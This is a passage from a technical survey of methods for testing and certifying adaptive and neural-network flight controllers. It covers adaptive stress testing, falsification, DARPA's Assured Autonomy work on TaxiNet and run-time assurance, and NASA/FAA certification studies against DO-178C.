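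A search for the lowest robustness value may return an unrealistic flight, such as one with a very unlikely gust. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely flight that ends in failure. It needs a probability model of the disturbances, and it scores a failing flight by summing the log probabilities of the disturbances in it.

Suppose gusts in successive seconds are independent and normally distributed, and two three-second gust sequences cause the same failure. One has a single gust of five standard deviations and two seconds of calm air, and the other has three gusts of two standard deviations each. The sequence of three smaller gusts is about 665 times as likely, so an engineer would probably want to fix that case first.

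Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the failure as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator modeled the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots, and the search had no access to much of its internal state.

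The search therefore chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the program can replay a promising beginning and try different continuations. It builds a tree of seed choices and runs more simulations on branches that have scored well, while still trying new ones.

Lee and colleagues tested encounters involving two and three aircraft and reported the results to the ACAS X developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to look for likely encounters in which only ACAS X failed. The same comparison would suit an adaptive flight control law and the existing fixed law. A certifier might learn more from a plausible flight in which only the adaptive law fails than from one in which both fail.

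### Mapping where an adaptive law fails

A single violation doesn't show how much of the flight envelope is unsafe. *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process to predict which parameter values meet a requirement. The method runs each new batch of simulations mostly where the predicted sign of the robustness value is least certain.

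The first example was an MRAC law controlling a simple plant with two unknown parameters. A proof showed that the tracking error converges to zero, but bounding the error while it converges was difficult. The requirement was that the error stay below 1 for 40 seconds. The model used 350 simulations to predict whether the requirement would be met at 40,401 combinations of the parameters. It misclassified 24% fewer combinations than a model built from simulations chosen by the closest competing method.

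They also tested a conventional autopilot on a detailed model of a de Havilland Beaver, a small propeller aircraft. The autopilot had to keep the aircraft within 35 feet of its starting altitude for 50 seconds while turning to a new heading. The search varied three starting angles and the aircraft's pitching inertia. After 500 simulations, the model used to predict whether the autopilot would meet this requirement was wrong, on average, for fewer than 3% of 937,692 combinations of these values. That could still be as many as 28,000 wrong predictions, and the average doesn't show how many were failing conditions predicted to be safe.

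With random disturbances, the same parameter values can pass in one flight and fail in another. *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) therefore predicts the probability of passing. On a noisy version of the MRAC example, with 450 simulations, its average error was 29 to 35% lower than that of the other sampling methods. The method assumes that robustness values are normally distributed with the same spread at every parameter setting. This is doubtful for an adaptive law near instability, where a small disturbance can make a large difference.

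*Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) compares several adaptive laws on wing rock, a common test that neither of the previous two studies covers. It uses random sampling rather than a guided search. The paper's own law came second at the settings from an earlier study, but did markedly better than all the others across 555 random settings and starting conditions.

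### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds a violation, anyone can replay the simulated flight to confirm that it occurs in the simulator. The violation may still come from a modelling error, so engineers need to reproduce it on a better model before attributing it to the aircraft. A search that finds no violation does not by itself prove that none exists, because one may occur under conditions that were not simulated.

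A failed search can be weak evidence that a system meets its requirements. In the 2026 edition of ARCH-COMP, no tool found an input that pushed the pressure in a steam condenser with a neural controller out of limits. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al., 2025) lists one tool that found such an input in all ten runs of the less constrained version, after 45 simulations on average. The benchmark was the same in 2026, but that tool did not take part.

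Engineers have tried to attach a number to a failed search in several ways.

Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the simulations fill the space of conditions, for example by the greatest distance from any condition to the nearest simulated one. This distance can help prove that a requirement holds only if there is a known limit on how fast the robustness value can change. In the fixed-gain example, the value changes by at most 4.5 per unit of *a* for *a* between −1 and −0.6. Five evenly spaced simulations leave no point more than 0.05 from a simulated one, so the value at any point is within 0.23 of a simulated value. The lowest simulated value is 0.46, so every *a* in that range meets the requirement. For a real aircraft, nobody knows this limit, and simulating five values for each of ten parameters in every combination would take nearly 10 million simulations.

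Confidence estimates from a Gaussian process rest on the assumption that the robustness value varies across conditions as the statistical model describes. The program estimates how smooth the robustness function is from the same few simulations, and that estimate can be wrong. When Quindlen and colleagues fixed the smoothness settings at their initial values, prediction errors sometimes grew as they added data.

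The tool Part-X uses Gaussian processes to bound the share of conditions that break a requirement. It divides the space of conditions into regions and fits a separate model in each, assuming that the robustness value is at least locally continuous. In ten runs it found no F-16 crash and gave a 95% upper bound of zero on the failing share. Other entries reported crashes in every run. If those crashes are real and the settings were the same, the failing region is extremely small or the bound is wrong. Part-X also gave a bound of zero for the steam condenser. In the less constrained version each team chose its own family of input signals, so that bound may be correct for the signals Part-X considered but not cover the violation found in 2025.

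Conformal prediction does not assume smoothness. The engineer runs 999 fresh random flights and records how far a surrogate overestimates the robustness value in each. If the largest overestimate is 0.4, the chance that the next random flight has a larger one is at most one in a thousand, so the chance that it has a predicted value above 0.4 and still violates the requirement is no higher. This assumes that the next flight comes from the same distribution as the 999, so the bound does not cover flights chosen by a search or kinds of damage missing from the distribution. As flights are added, the bound shrinks no faster than that of a Monte Carlo campaign.

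### Adaptive laws and long memory

Falsification suits adaptive laws because it needs only a simulator, which can include the lags and limits that complicate proofs. The requirement being tested can also cover the adapted gains.

In one example, the damaged roll plant has both lags, slow adaptation (γ = 0.1) and the bent flap, and the gain must stay below 10. After ten minutes the gain is about 6.0, which gives a robustness value of +4.0. If the optimiser raises the roll acceleration caused by the flap from 3 to 7 degrees per second squared, the robustness value drops to about −0.3, violating the requirement. The final tracking error is about 0.2 degrees per second in both flights, so a score based on tracking error would have given the search little guidance.

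Long memory makes the search harder because a failure may occur long after its cause. With the original flap, the closed loop becomes unstable only after about 88 minutes. If a gust history has one value every two seconds, a ten-second flight needs five values and a 90-minute flight needs 2,700. Each simulation also takes 540 times as long. Changing an early gust may alter the gain slightly without changing the worst roll rate so far, so an optimiser that scores only the roll rate gets no guidance from that change.

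As in a Monte Carlo campaign, an engineer can shorten the simulated flights by varying the starting gain. If the roll plant starts with a gain of 15, even a roll of 0.1 degrees per second grows past the 12-degree limit within ten seconds. But a real flight might never reach a gain of 15, for instance because projection prevents it. The engineer would then have to find a flight history that produces this gain, or show that none exists.

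## DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

Proofs, simulation campaigns and searches for failures normally end before an aircraft enters service. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a program to continue this work during operation. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* gives the goal as "technology for continual assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber Physical Systems". A cyber-physical system is a computer-controlled machine, such as an aircraft or a car. It is learning-enabled if any component's behaviour comes from a learning process. This includes neural networks with frozen weights as well as those that keep learning.

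DARPA defines continual assurance as assurance "provided provisionally at design time" and then monitored, updated and evaluated in operation as the system and its environment change. Current practice, according to DARPA, assumes that a system does not learn or evolve after deployment. Adaptive laws violate that assumption because they are designed to change in operation. A frozen network satisfies it, but the network's surroundings can drift away from its training data, and the evidence collected before deployment may then stop applying. The two networks in the program's aviation work were frozen, so their results mostly concern drift in the surroundings.

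### Dates, teams and vehicles

DARPA said in *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (January 2020) that the program's first phase had recently ended after 18 months, which puts its start around the middle of 2018. For each vehicle, an evaluation team set the problems and technology teams supplied the tools.

| Vehicle | Evaluation team | Technology teams | First-phase task |
|---|---|---|---|
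| Small aircraft | Boeing | UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace, SGT | Taxi along a centreline and avoid obstacles |
| Polaris MRZR off-road vehicle | US Army ground vehicle centre | HRL Laboratories | Follow a path around obstacles |
| Underwater vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University, University of Pennsylvania | Inspect structures on the seafloor |

In the second phase, the aviation work moved to collision avoidance, with a flight demonstration in 2021. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still listed the program in May 2022.

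### TaxiNet

Researchers have analysed Boeing's experimental taxiing system, TaxiNet, more than anything else in the program. A camera on the right wing points forward along the runway. From each image, a neural network, the only learned component, estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another image.

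In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI, Berkeley's toolkit for simulation-based testing, to look for failures in the system. The program funded part of the work. Two of the team were from Boeing, but Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images the network had been trained on. The researchers rendered the camera images in the X-Plane flight simulator and varied the starting position, heading, clouds, rain and time of day across 30-second runs.

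Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since runs could start up to 8 metres away, the test gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within that limit and required it to stay there afterwards. Random runs were enough to find failures. In about 4,000 of them, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

Plotting the results against each condition showed that the network did badly in the early morning, on clear afternoons, and where another runway crossed the test runway and hid the markings. On clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and when Fremont and colleagues switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also replayed the failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every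 time, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

They retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

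The last network did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained networks over the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, adding images of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%. So finding a counterexample doesn't provide a reliable way to fix the network, and every retrained network needs to be fully tested again. The new training images also came from the same range of conditions as the tests, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

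DARPA credits the Berkeley, Collins and SGT tools with "provably enhancing system safety" in its announcement. Fremont and colleagues are more cautious about their part, calling a 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system and noting that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

### A network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied reachability analysis to a camera-based taxiing controller by training a second network to supply the images. The controller was a small network from earlier research on the same task. NASA and the National Science Foundation, not DARPA, funded the work.

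The image network, or generator, takes the aircraft's position and heading plus two free numbers between −1 and 1 that represent everything else that changes the view, such as whether a centreline dash is in sight. It outputs an 8-by-16-pixel image. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128, small enough for existing verification tools to handle.

Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angles that any generated image could cause. They then used a simple model of the aircraft moving at 5 metres per second to find which cells it could enter next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. When it starts with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centreline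 within 16 seconds and remains there.

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof covers only generated images, so it doesn't address the afternoon shadows that caused Boeing's network to fail. They also narrowed the two free numbers to ±0.8 after early verification results showed that the generator often produced faulty images near the limits. That may be sensible, but it means the proof covers fewer cases.

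Katz and colleagues judged the generator by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. This measure is useful for comparing generators, but any simulator image at a nonzero distance is outside the verified set, and the controller might respond to it differently than to the nearest generated image. As a next step, they suggest verifying a margin of pixel changes around every generated image.

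Later work improved the verification calculation more than its link to real camera images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) analyses several control steps together, which preserves relations between them that the cell-by-cell method loses. With cells twice as large in each direction, a two-step version could prove the taxiing aircraft safe at 3 seconds, but the original method could not. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) says there is still no established way to model the range of real images mathematically.

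*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the probability of failure. It sorts TaxiNet's estimates into a few classes and models the closed loop as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. If the state contains only position and heading, the model treats errors in successive images as independent. Suppose 1% of images produce bad estimates and five bad estimates in a row send the aircraft off the runway. If the errors were independent, the chance that five given consecutive images all produce bad estimates would be about one in 10 billion. But a shadow that spoils every image for several seconds could send the aircraft off the runway whenever it appears.

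### Run-time assurance

Because none of these analyses makes the network trustworthy, run-time assurance adds a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The idea is older than the program. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works in much the same way, except that it takes over from a pilot rather than a network.

The engineer first finds a recovery region, a set of states from which the backup provably keeps the aircraft safe. Switching to the backup outside this region may be too late. The monitor also cannot wait until the aircraft reaches the region's edge, because the network keeps control while the monitor detects the problem and the switch takes effect. At each check, the computer therefore does the following:

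1. It estimates the aircraft's state from trusted sensors, with a limit on the error.
2. It bounds every state the aircraft could enter before a switch ordered at the next check would take effect, whatever the network commands.
3. If all those states are in the recovery region, the network keeps control until the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over now.

The safety argument works one check at a time. If a check passes, the aircraft will still be in the recovery region when a switch ordered at the next check takes effect, so the backup takes over in time if that next check fails. For this to hold, the delay in step 2 has to include the interval between checks as well as the time to compute and act.

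The damaged roll plant, with a = +1 and an aileron that stops at 20 degrees, shows how much margin this takes. A backup with a fixed gain of 2/3 recovers from any roll rate below 60 degrees per second. The worst a faulty network can do is hold full aileron in the direction of the roll, so that p′ = p + 60. After a delay of τ seconds, the roll rate is (p + 60)e^τ − 60. Keeping this below 60 requires

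p < 120e^(−τ) − 60

With a total delay of 0.2 seconds, the backup must take over once the roll rate reaches 38 degrees per second, or 33 if the sensor may be off by 5 degrees per second. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the limit is 13 degrees per second. At 0.69 seconds the limit is zero, so the network can't be left in control at any roll rate.

If the structure can withstand only 30 degrees per second, the recovery region shrinks, and a delay of 0.2 seconds lowers the switching limit to about 14 degrees per second. A pilot trying to roll quickly would keep triggering the backup.

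### A deliberately bad network

Collins Aerospace built a run-time assurance system for TaxiNet. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline without the network. One integrates velocity from GPS, another finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third integrates measured acceleration. A selector picks the estimate with the least uncertainty. A contingency manager predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that both components meet their specifications.

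To test the system, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The set times of day suggest that these were simulations. Cofer shows example runs but gives no failure rate.

The slow command matters because halting on a runway is itself hazardous. If an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off towards the edge, the delay is one second, and a faulty network can steer 10 degrees further outwards, the backup then straightens the wheels and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. By Katz and colleagues' equations, the aircraft moves up to 4.1 metres sideways before it stops, compared with 0.9 metres at half the speed. Slowing down early can therefore avoid a halt and gives the network time to recover.

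The monitors also have weaknesses. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration becomes 4.5 metres of position error after 30 seconds, so the inertial monitor is useful only briefly. The image-processing monitor relies on the same painted line as the network, and the system uses its output to correct the GPS position. If the monitor picked up the wrong line at a runway crossing, it could corrupt both its own estimate and the GPS position.

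DARPA also reports that, during a taxi exercise on a real aircraft, the program's tools detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the camera view was noisy or obscured, they stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. This shows that the tools worked together on real hardware, but DARPA's account does not give the number of trials, missed detections or false alarms.

### Monitors that learn

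A monitor can also check whether conditions suit the network, without measuring the aircraft's position. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues trained such monitors for TaxiNet on 500 simulations, again with program funding. Each monitor was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that engineers can read. It had to predict failures at least five time steps ahead, to leave time for a response.

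The first monitor received only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It learned to issue alerts on clear afternoons, but the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centreline. A second monitor also received information about skid marks. After ten time steps on a marked stretch, it switched to the backup, a simple program imitating a human driver, which steered the aircraft back towards the centre.

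Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark in their tests but removed it because its effect was negligible. A single mark is easier to cope with than a long stretch of them, so the two results are compatible. But a monitor can't react to a condition its designers left out, and the same research group had reasonably decided that tyre marks didn't matter.

Vanderbilt University's monitors check for unfamiliar images. According to the university's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, they rely largely on inductive conformal prediction, a version of the method that gave bounds for failed searches. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* lists several types of network for scoring how unusual an image is, and evaluations on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle.

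One way to score an image is to have a neural network compress and reconstruct it, then measure how much the result differs from the original. The monitor compares this score with those of a set of familiar images held back from training, such as 999 of them, and raises an alarm if fewer than 1% score as high. About 1% of familiar images then cause false alarms, which at ten images a second means one every ten seconds on average. A threshold of one in 100,000 reduces this to about one every 2.8 hours, but it requires about 100,000 held-back images and makes the monitor miss more unfamiliar images.

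Combining evidence from successive images helps, but waiting for ten images adds a second of delay, more than the damaged roll plant allows. The statistical guarantee applies only to false alarms, not to how many unfamiliar images the monitor will miss or to familiar images on which the network is wrong.

### Where the proof burden goes

Run-time assurance replaces a proof about the network with proofs about the system around it. Engineers must establish the recovery region, the limits on sensor error, the longest possible delay, and the worst motion the network can cause during that delay. Lyapunov, sum-of-squares and reachability methods can do much of this, and the backup is usually simple enough for them. Returning control to the network must also be justified, because switching back and forth can destabilise a loop, as the roll plant's alternating gains did. More fundamentally, Cofer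 questions whether engineers can always find a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network.

The switching rule can also become complicated. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, learn it from experience. A learned rule might avoid needless switches, but it then needs verification itself. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* instead generates conditions on the network's outputs that keep the whole system safe, and a monitor can check them in operation.

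Because the monitor can miss failures, the network itself must not fail too often. The best retrained TaxiNet left the runway in 0.5% of 30-second runs, equivalent to 0.6 times an hour. To reduce this to once in 100,000 hours, the monitor and backup could fail only one of every 60,000 times they are needed. Normal taxiing would be easier than these tests, which often started far from the centreline, but any network that often needs the backup would require a very reliable monitor and backup.

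The most serious objection to run-time assurance for adaptive flight control is that a safe backup may not exist. An aircraft on the ground can stop, but one in the air needs a backup controller that can keep it flying. The roll plant's backup gain of 2/3 works only while a is below 2. If damage raises a beyond that, the recovery region vanishes and the monitor has no safe backup to switch to. An adaptive law might save the aircraft by raising its gain, but a monitor designed for the undamaged aircraft could take control away from it. Run-time assurance suits a network that performs better than a safe alternative, but it helps much less when the learning component is needed because no fixed law can control the aircraft.

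### Collision avoidance in flight

In the second phase, Boeing supplied a network that plans a path around another aircraft. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained it in a simplified two-dimensional simulation, then fed its path to the existing autopilot as a series of waypoints. They assumed an intruder that never reacts and perfect knowledge of both aircraft.

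In more than 10,000 random simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that it needs an assurance monitor. They say that in most failures the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. A backup that took over at that point could not have helped either, so the monitor would have to act earlier. They demonstrated the system on a Cessna 208 at Grant County International Airport in Washington in 2021, and left the flight data for a separate paper.

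Cofer (2023) describes the Collins monitor for this system in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The monitor predicts the intruder's path and the aircraft's own path under both the network's plan and a conventional backup plan, checks the separation, and selects a plan. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network. Marabou, a network verifier, found a real defect in the Boeing network, which did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance. Marabou proved that the network behaves correctly in another case, where the two aircraft fly in the same direction dangerously close together.

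Cofer says in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that run-time assurance guaranteed there would be no unintended behaviour in a flight demonstration. That guarantee can be no more reliable than the predicted paths, because both plans may become unsafe before the next check if the intruder turns unexpectedly.

### Other tools and what came afterwards

The program also produced general engineering tools. Vanderbilt's toolchain combines system models, training, testing, network verification and assurance cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. One target was to verify networks as large as VGG-16, an image classifier, in under an hour. Collins used the Resolute tool to build an assurance case from the system's design. HRL used computer-checked proofs for a component that separates the ground from obstacles in laser scans. Galois' *Assured Learning* sets out plans for automated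 tests of learned controllers and for run-time monitors written in Copilot, a language the company created with NASA.

DARPA does not seem to have published a final evaluation that used the same measures for every team. Most of the evidence comes from researchers in the program, often working with the company that built the system. The work by Katz and colleagues had separate funding, but it used a different network and simulated images.

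Collins based its architecture on ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard that predates the program and covers limiting the behaviour of complex functions in unmanned aircraft. By 2023, Collins had also completed a study with the European aviation regulator EASA on formal methods for machine learning, and a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee was drafting certification guidance, AS6983. Cofer's talk covers the study and the draft guidance alongside the program's results but doesn't show that either resulted from the program. DARPA's later Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program instead combines learned components with explicit rules.

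In 2023, Cofer thought certification could begin with networks whose failure would have only minor consequences, or with small networks that have a few well-defined numerical inputs. He expected vision networks to remain difficult to certify wherever the highest assurance is required. That would include a production version of TaxiNet if its failure could be catastrophic.

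## NASA and FAA studies on certifying adaptive systems

Cofer's suggestions about where certification might begin concern networks with fixed weights. Since at least 2005, NASA researchers and contractors for NASA and the FAA had studied control laws that keep adapting in flight, which are harder to certify. They mostly took a type of adaptive controller and assessed whether it could meet the objectives of DO-178B or its 2011 successor, DO-178C. None of them tried to certify a real product, so their results are informed judgements about what evidence a certifier would find missing.

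### Jacklin's list of gaps

In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005), Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues argued that the real difficulty was proving that an adaptive law learns the right values, learns them fast enough and stays stable while learning. Testers cannot fix the starting conditions, because the law may have to restart in flight after a computer reset or when the pilot switches it on. If the law has more parameters than the aircraft's motion can determine, different starting values may lead to different answers.

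Poor excitation is also a problem. When the law is controlling the aircraft well, most of the remaining variation in the measurements is sensor noise, and the algorithm starts fitting that noise. The usual remedies are to add test signals or pause learning, but Jacklin and colleagues considered these very hard to verify by analysis.

In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) grouped DO-178B's guidance under 25 headings and marked six as harder to satisfy for adaptive control laws: performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, the certification plan and development records. The other 19, including source code and configuration management, seemed no harder than for ordinary flight software.

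Some developers had argued that existing methods could satisfy every item. Jacklin agreed that developers could write the documents, but DO-178B gives no measure of whether a requirement or test plan is good enough. The FAA and the engineer it has authorised to review the project make that judgement, and they had no approved adaptive law to compare a new one with.

Development records are a problem because engineers usually tune adaptive laws by trial and error and seldom write down what failed. Under DO-178B, they should define the tests before they write the code.

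Redundancy is another gap, because two adaptive laws may disagree even when both are working correctly. According to Jacklin, the preferred arrangement is two systems that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. Suppose two channels run the roll-rate law on the damaged aircraft with γ = 10 and γ = 5, both starting at k = 2/3, and the first channel controls the aircraft. After a gust of 1 degree per second, the first channel's gain stops at about 2.2 and the second's at about 1.4. At the next roll of 5 degrees per second, the first channel commands 11 degrees of aileron and the second commands 7.

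Jacklin doubted that Lyapunov proofs would ever be enough for certification and expected detailed simulation to provide more of the evidence. He objected that the proofs give no rate of convergence, that they depend on a plant model which damage would change, and that few certifiers could follow them. The first objection is only partly right, because with projection the roll-rate proof bounds the tracking error at each moment after a gust, although it doesn't show how fast the gain approaches its ideal value. The second also applies to simulation, since a simulator needs a model of the damaged wing.

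### The FAA study and its example controller

In the first phase of the FAA-sponsored study, NASA's Langley Research Center surveyed adaptive methods and their safety problems. In the second, Honeywell compared one example with the certification rules. The FAA issued the combined report in 2016, but Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj seem to have published Honeywell's part earlier, in *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (2013).

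Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that nobody could assess adaptive systems in general, because the types differ too much. They left out frozen networks and gain schedules, and also genetic algorithms and self-modifying programs, which seemed extremely difficult to model. Their example was a flight controller that works as follows:

1. A fixed control law flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
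2. Meanwhile, the computer compares the aircraft's motion with an expected response and updates a set of parameters.
3. A trigger puts the updated parameters into use. It may come from the pilot, from a system that monitors the aircraft's health, or from a detected failure.

The two main requirements were that the parameters stay within predetermined ranges that guarantee stability and controllability, and that the control error shrink to within an arbitrarily small distance of zero. Most proofs cannot establish the second under a lasting disturbance. In the roll-rate example with a disturbance of up to 3, even a fixed law with the ideal gain leaves an error of up to 1 degree per second. An applicant would have to state an error bound that the law can meet.

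Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that testing alone could not cover the infinitely many values in a parameter's range. Airspeed also has infinitely many values, but engineers test software that depends on it by dividing the speeds into equivalence classes, within which they expect the software to behave alike, and testing a few speeds from each. Adaptive laws are harder to test because engineers have no accepted way to divide what a law may have learned into such classes.

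### Five safety objectives

Before turning to the software, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote five safety objectives for the whole system:

1. **The adaptive algorithm is stable and converges.** Engineers prove this during development, for the algorithm and for the closed loop, and state every assumption behind the proof.
2. **It stays stable and convergent in flight.** The computer limits the inputs and the learned parameters, checks the assumptions that it can check, and starts a recovery if one fails.
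3. **It takes control only when appropriate.** Health monitoring, or a running estimate of confidence in what the law has learned, decides when.
4. **Switching it on or off is safe.** The computer fades from one law to the other, and the adaptive part may learn beforehand so that it is ready.
5. **It does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution.** Learning pauses when the motion carries too little information.

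A dead band on the error is one way to meet the fifth objective. In the earlier drift example, a bent flap drove k from 2/3 to about 48 in an hour. If adaptation stops whenever the error is below 1 degree per second, k stops growing after half a second, at about 1.9. The law then never removes the remaining steady roll rate of about 0.6 degrees per second. The designer also needs to know roughly how large the disturbances will be to choose the band.

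Learning before the trigger, suggested under the fourth objective, suits some laws better than others. The example controller identifies the aircraft's parameters, which it can do while another law controls the aircraft. The roll-rate law adjusts its gain directly, so it depends on each change affecting the aircraft's response. Suppose the damaged aircraft is under the fixed gain of 2/3 and the pilot asks for 10 degrees per second. The aircraft rolls at 30 degrees per second, and k has no effect on the roll rate because it is not yet in use. With γ = 10, the rule k′ = γep raises k by 6,000 every second until the trigger arrives or a limit stops it.

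### DO-178C, objective by objective

The Honeywell team then worked through the software objectives for the example controller. The table gives the main difficulties.

| DO-178C subject | Why adaptation makes it harder | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking requirements down into code | Stability and convergence may get lost on the way | Use the mathematical model of the system as the software requirement |
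| Computer resources | Learned values may affect memory use and the longest computing time | Set limits and monitor them in flight |
| Tracing code to requirements | Reviewers cannot easily show that the code has all the intended behaviour and no other | Formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically |
| Testing the finished code | Testers cannot cover every learned state or easily predict the right result | Formal methods to produce test cases and expected results, plus Monte Carlo simulation |
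| Structural coverage | Executing all the code does not exercise all the learned states | Static analysis and proofs, plus a coverage measure that does not yet exist |
| Qualifying tools | A tool may have to generate adaptive code or simulate everything the law could do | None listed |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. In the roll-rate law, the adaptation rule could be a single line that any test flight would execute, so full coverage would not show how the aircraft behaves at a gain of 15. Cofer (2023) similarly argues that tests of neural networks reach 100% coverage too easily and cannot detect unintended behaviour.

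Wilkinson and colleagues thought that a few objectives, such as keeping software partitions separate, might be no harder to meet than usual. They ran out of resources before finishing the table, and for some objectives they could not decide whether adaptation made them harder to meet.

### What they recommended and what was missing

The main recommendation is to settle most of the safety argument before software development begins. An applicant would first write a safety case that links explicit safety claims to evidence. The applicant would then derive the system requirements from the safety case, including when adaptation may start, the range allowed for each learned parameter, and what happens if a parameter leaves its range. Finally, the applicant would use DO-178C to show that the code meets those requirements.

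Wilkinson and colleagues wanted certifiers to give more credit for analysis, simulation and formal proof, and to rely less on testing. They preferred DO-178C to DO-178B partly because DO-178C's supplements on formal methods and model-based development already allow some of this credit. They also recommended discrete-time models for digital controllers, which would avoid the mismatch between continuous-time proofs and a flight computer that updates at intervals.

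The team believed that all this would fit the existing regulatory framework without major change, but said that some of the necessary tools didn't exist. Engineers lacked a way to divide the learned state space, meaning all the combinations of values that the law might learn, into a manageable number of equivalence classes. They also lacked a measure of how much of that space their evidence covered. The team found further gaps in the tools for showing that compiled code meets its requirements and finishes its calculations in time. It recommended trying the whole method on a real adaptive law, such as an L1 controller.

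### Are parameter limits enough?

An applicant who follows the recommendation to keep each parameter in a verifiable range can still make the frozen-time error by testing only fixed gains. On the undamaged roll plant with an actuator lag, badly timed switches between gains of 0 and 30 made the roll grow, but a range limiter would never have intervened.

Besides a range, Wilkinson and colleagues ask for a stability proof for the closed loop as part of their first objective. A proof that let the gain change as it does in flight would expose the mistake, so a certifier should ask whether the proof covers changing parameters, and how fast they can change.

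Equivalence classes could lead to the same error. Suppose an engineer divides the gains from 0 to 30 into three classes and tests the aircraft at 5, 15 and 25. All three tests succeed, but jumps between the classes cause the dangerous motion. Useful classes for an adaptive law would probably have to include how the parameters change, or the histories that led to them, as well as their values.

The fallback needs similar care. For parameters that affect only efficiency, the suggestion in the NASA phase was to return to the middle of the permitted range when an estimate goes outside it, with a warning that a sudden jump in a control parameter might be unsafe. The midpoint itself can also be a problem. If projection keeps k between −5 and 5, the midpoint is 0, which means no feedback, and the damaged roll plant then doubles its roll rate every 0.69 seconds.

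The two phases also conflict over limits and backups. NASA's analysts thought it might be impossible to set useful limits or provide a backup for laws that adjust control gains directly, so safety would rest entirely on analysis done before deployment. Honeywell then recommended both limits and a fallback. Its method is therefore most convincing when the range of possible damage is modest. It offers less for severe, unforeseen damage, when a direct adaptive law might be the only way to keep the aircraft under control.

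### The Rockwell Collins and SIFT survey

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a broader study by Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT for NASA, covers artificial intelligence as well as adaptive control, in both piloted and unmanned aircraft. It sorts the algorithms into categories and identifies the certification gaps and challenges of each. This fits Honeywell's conclusion that a single verdict on all adaptive systems would be of little use. Like the FAA study, it traces the main barrier to the certification rules' assumption that engineers can establish correct behaviour before operation.

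### Rushby's safety case

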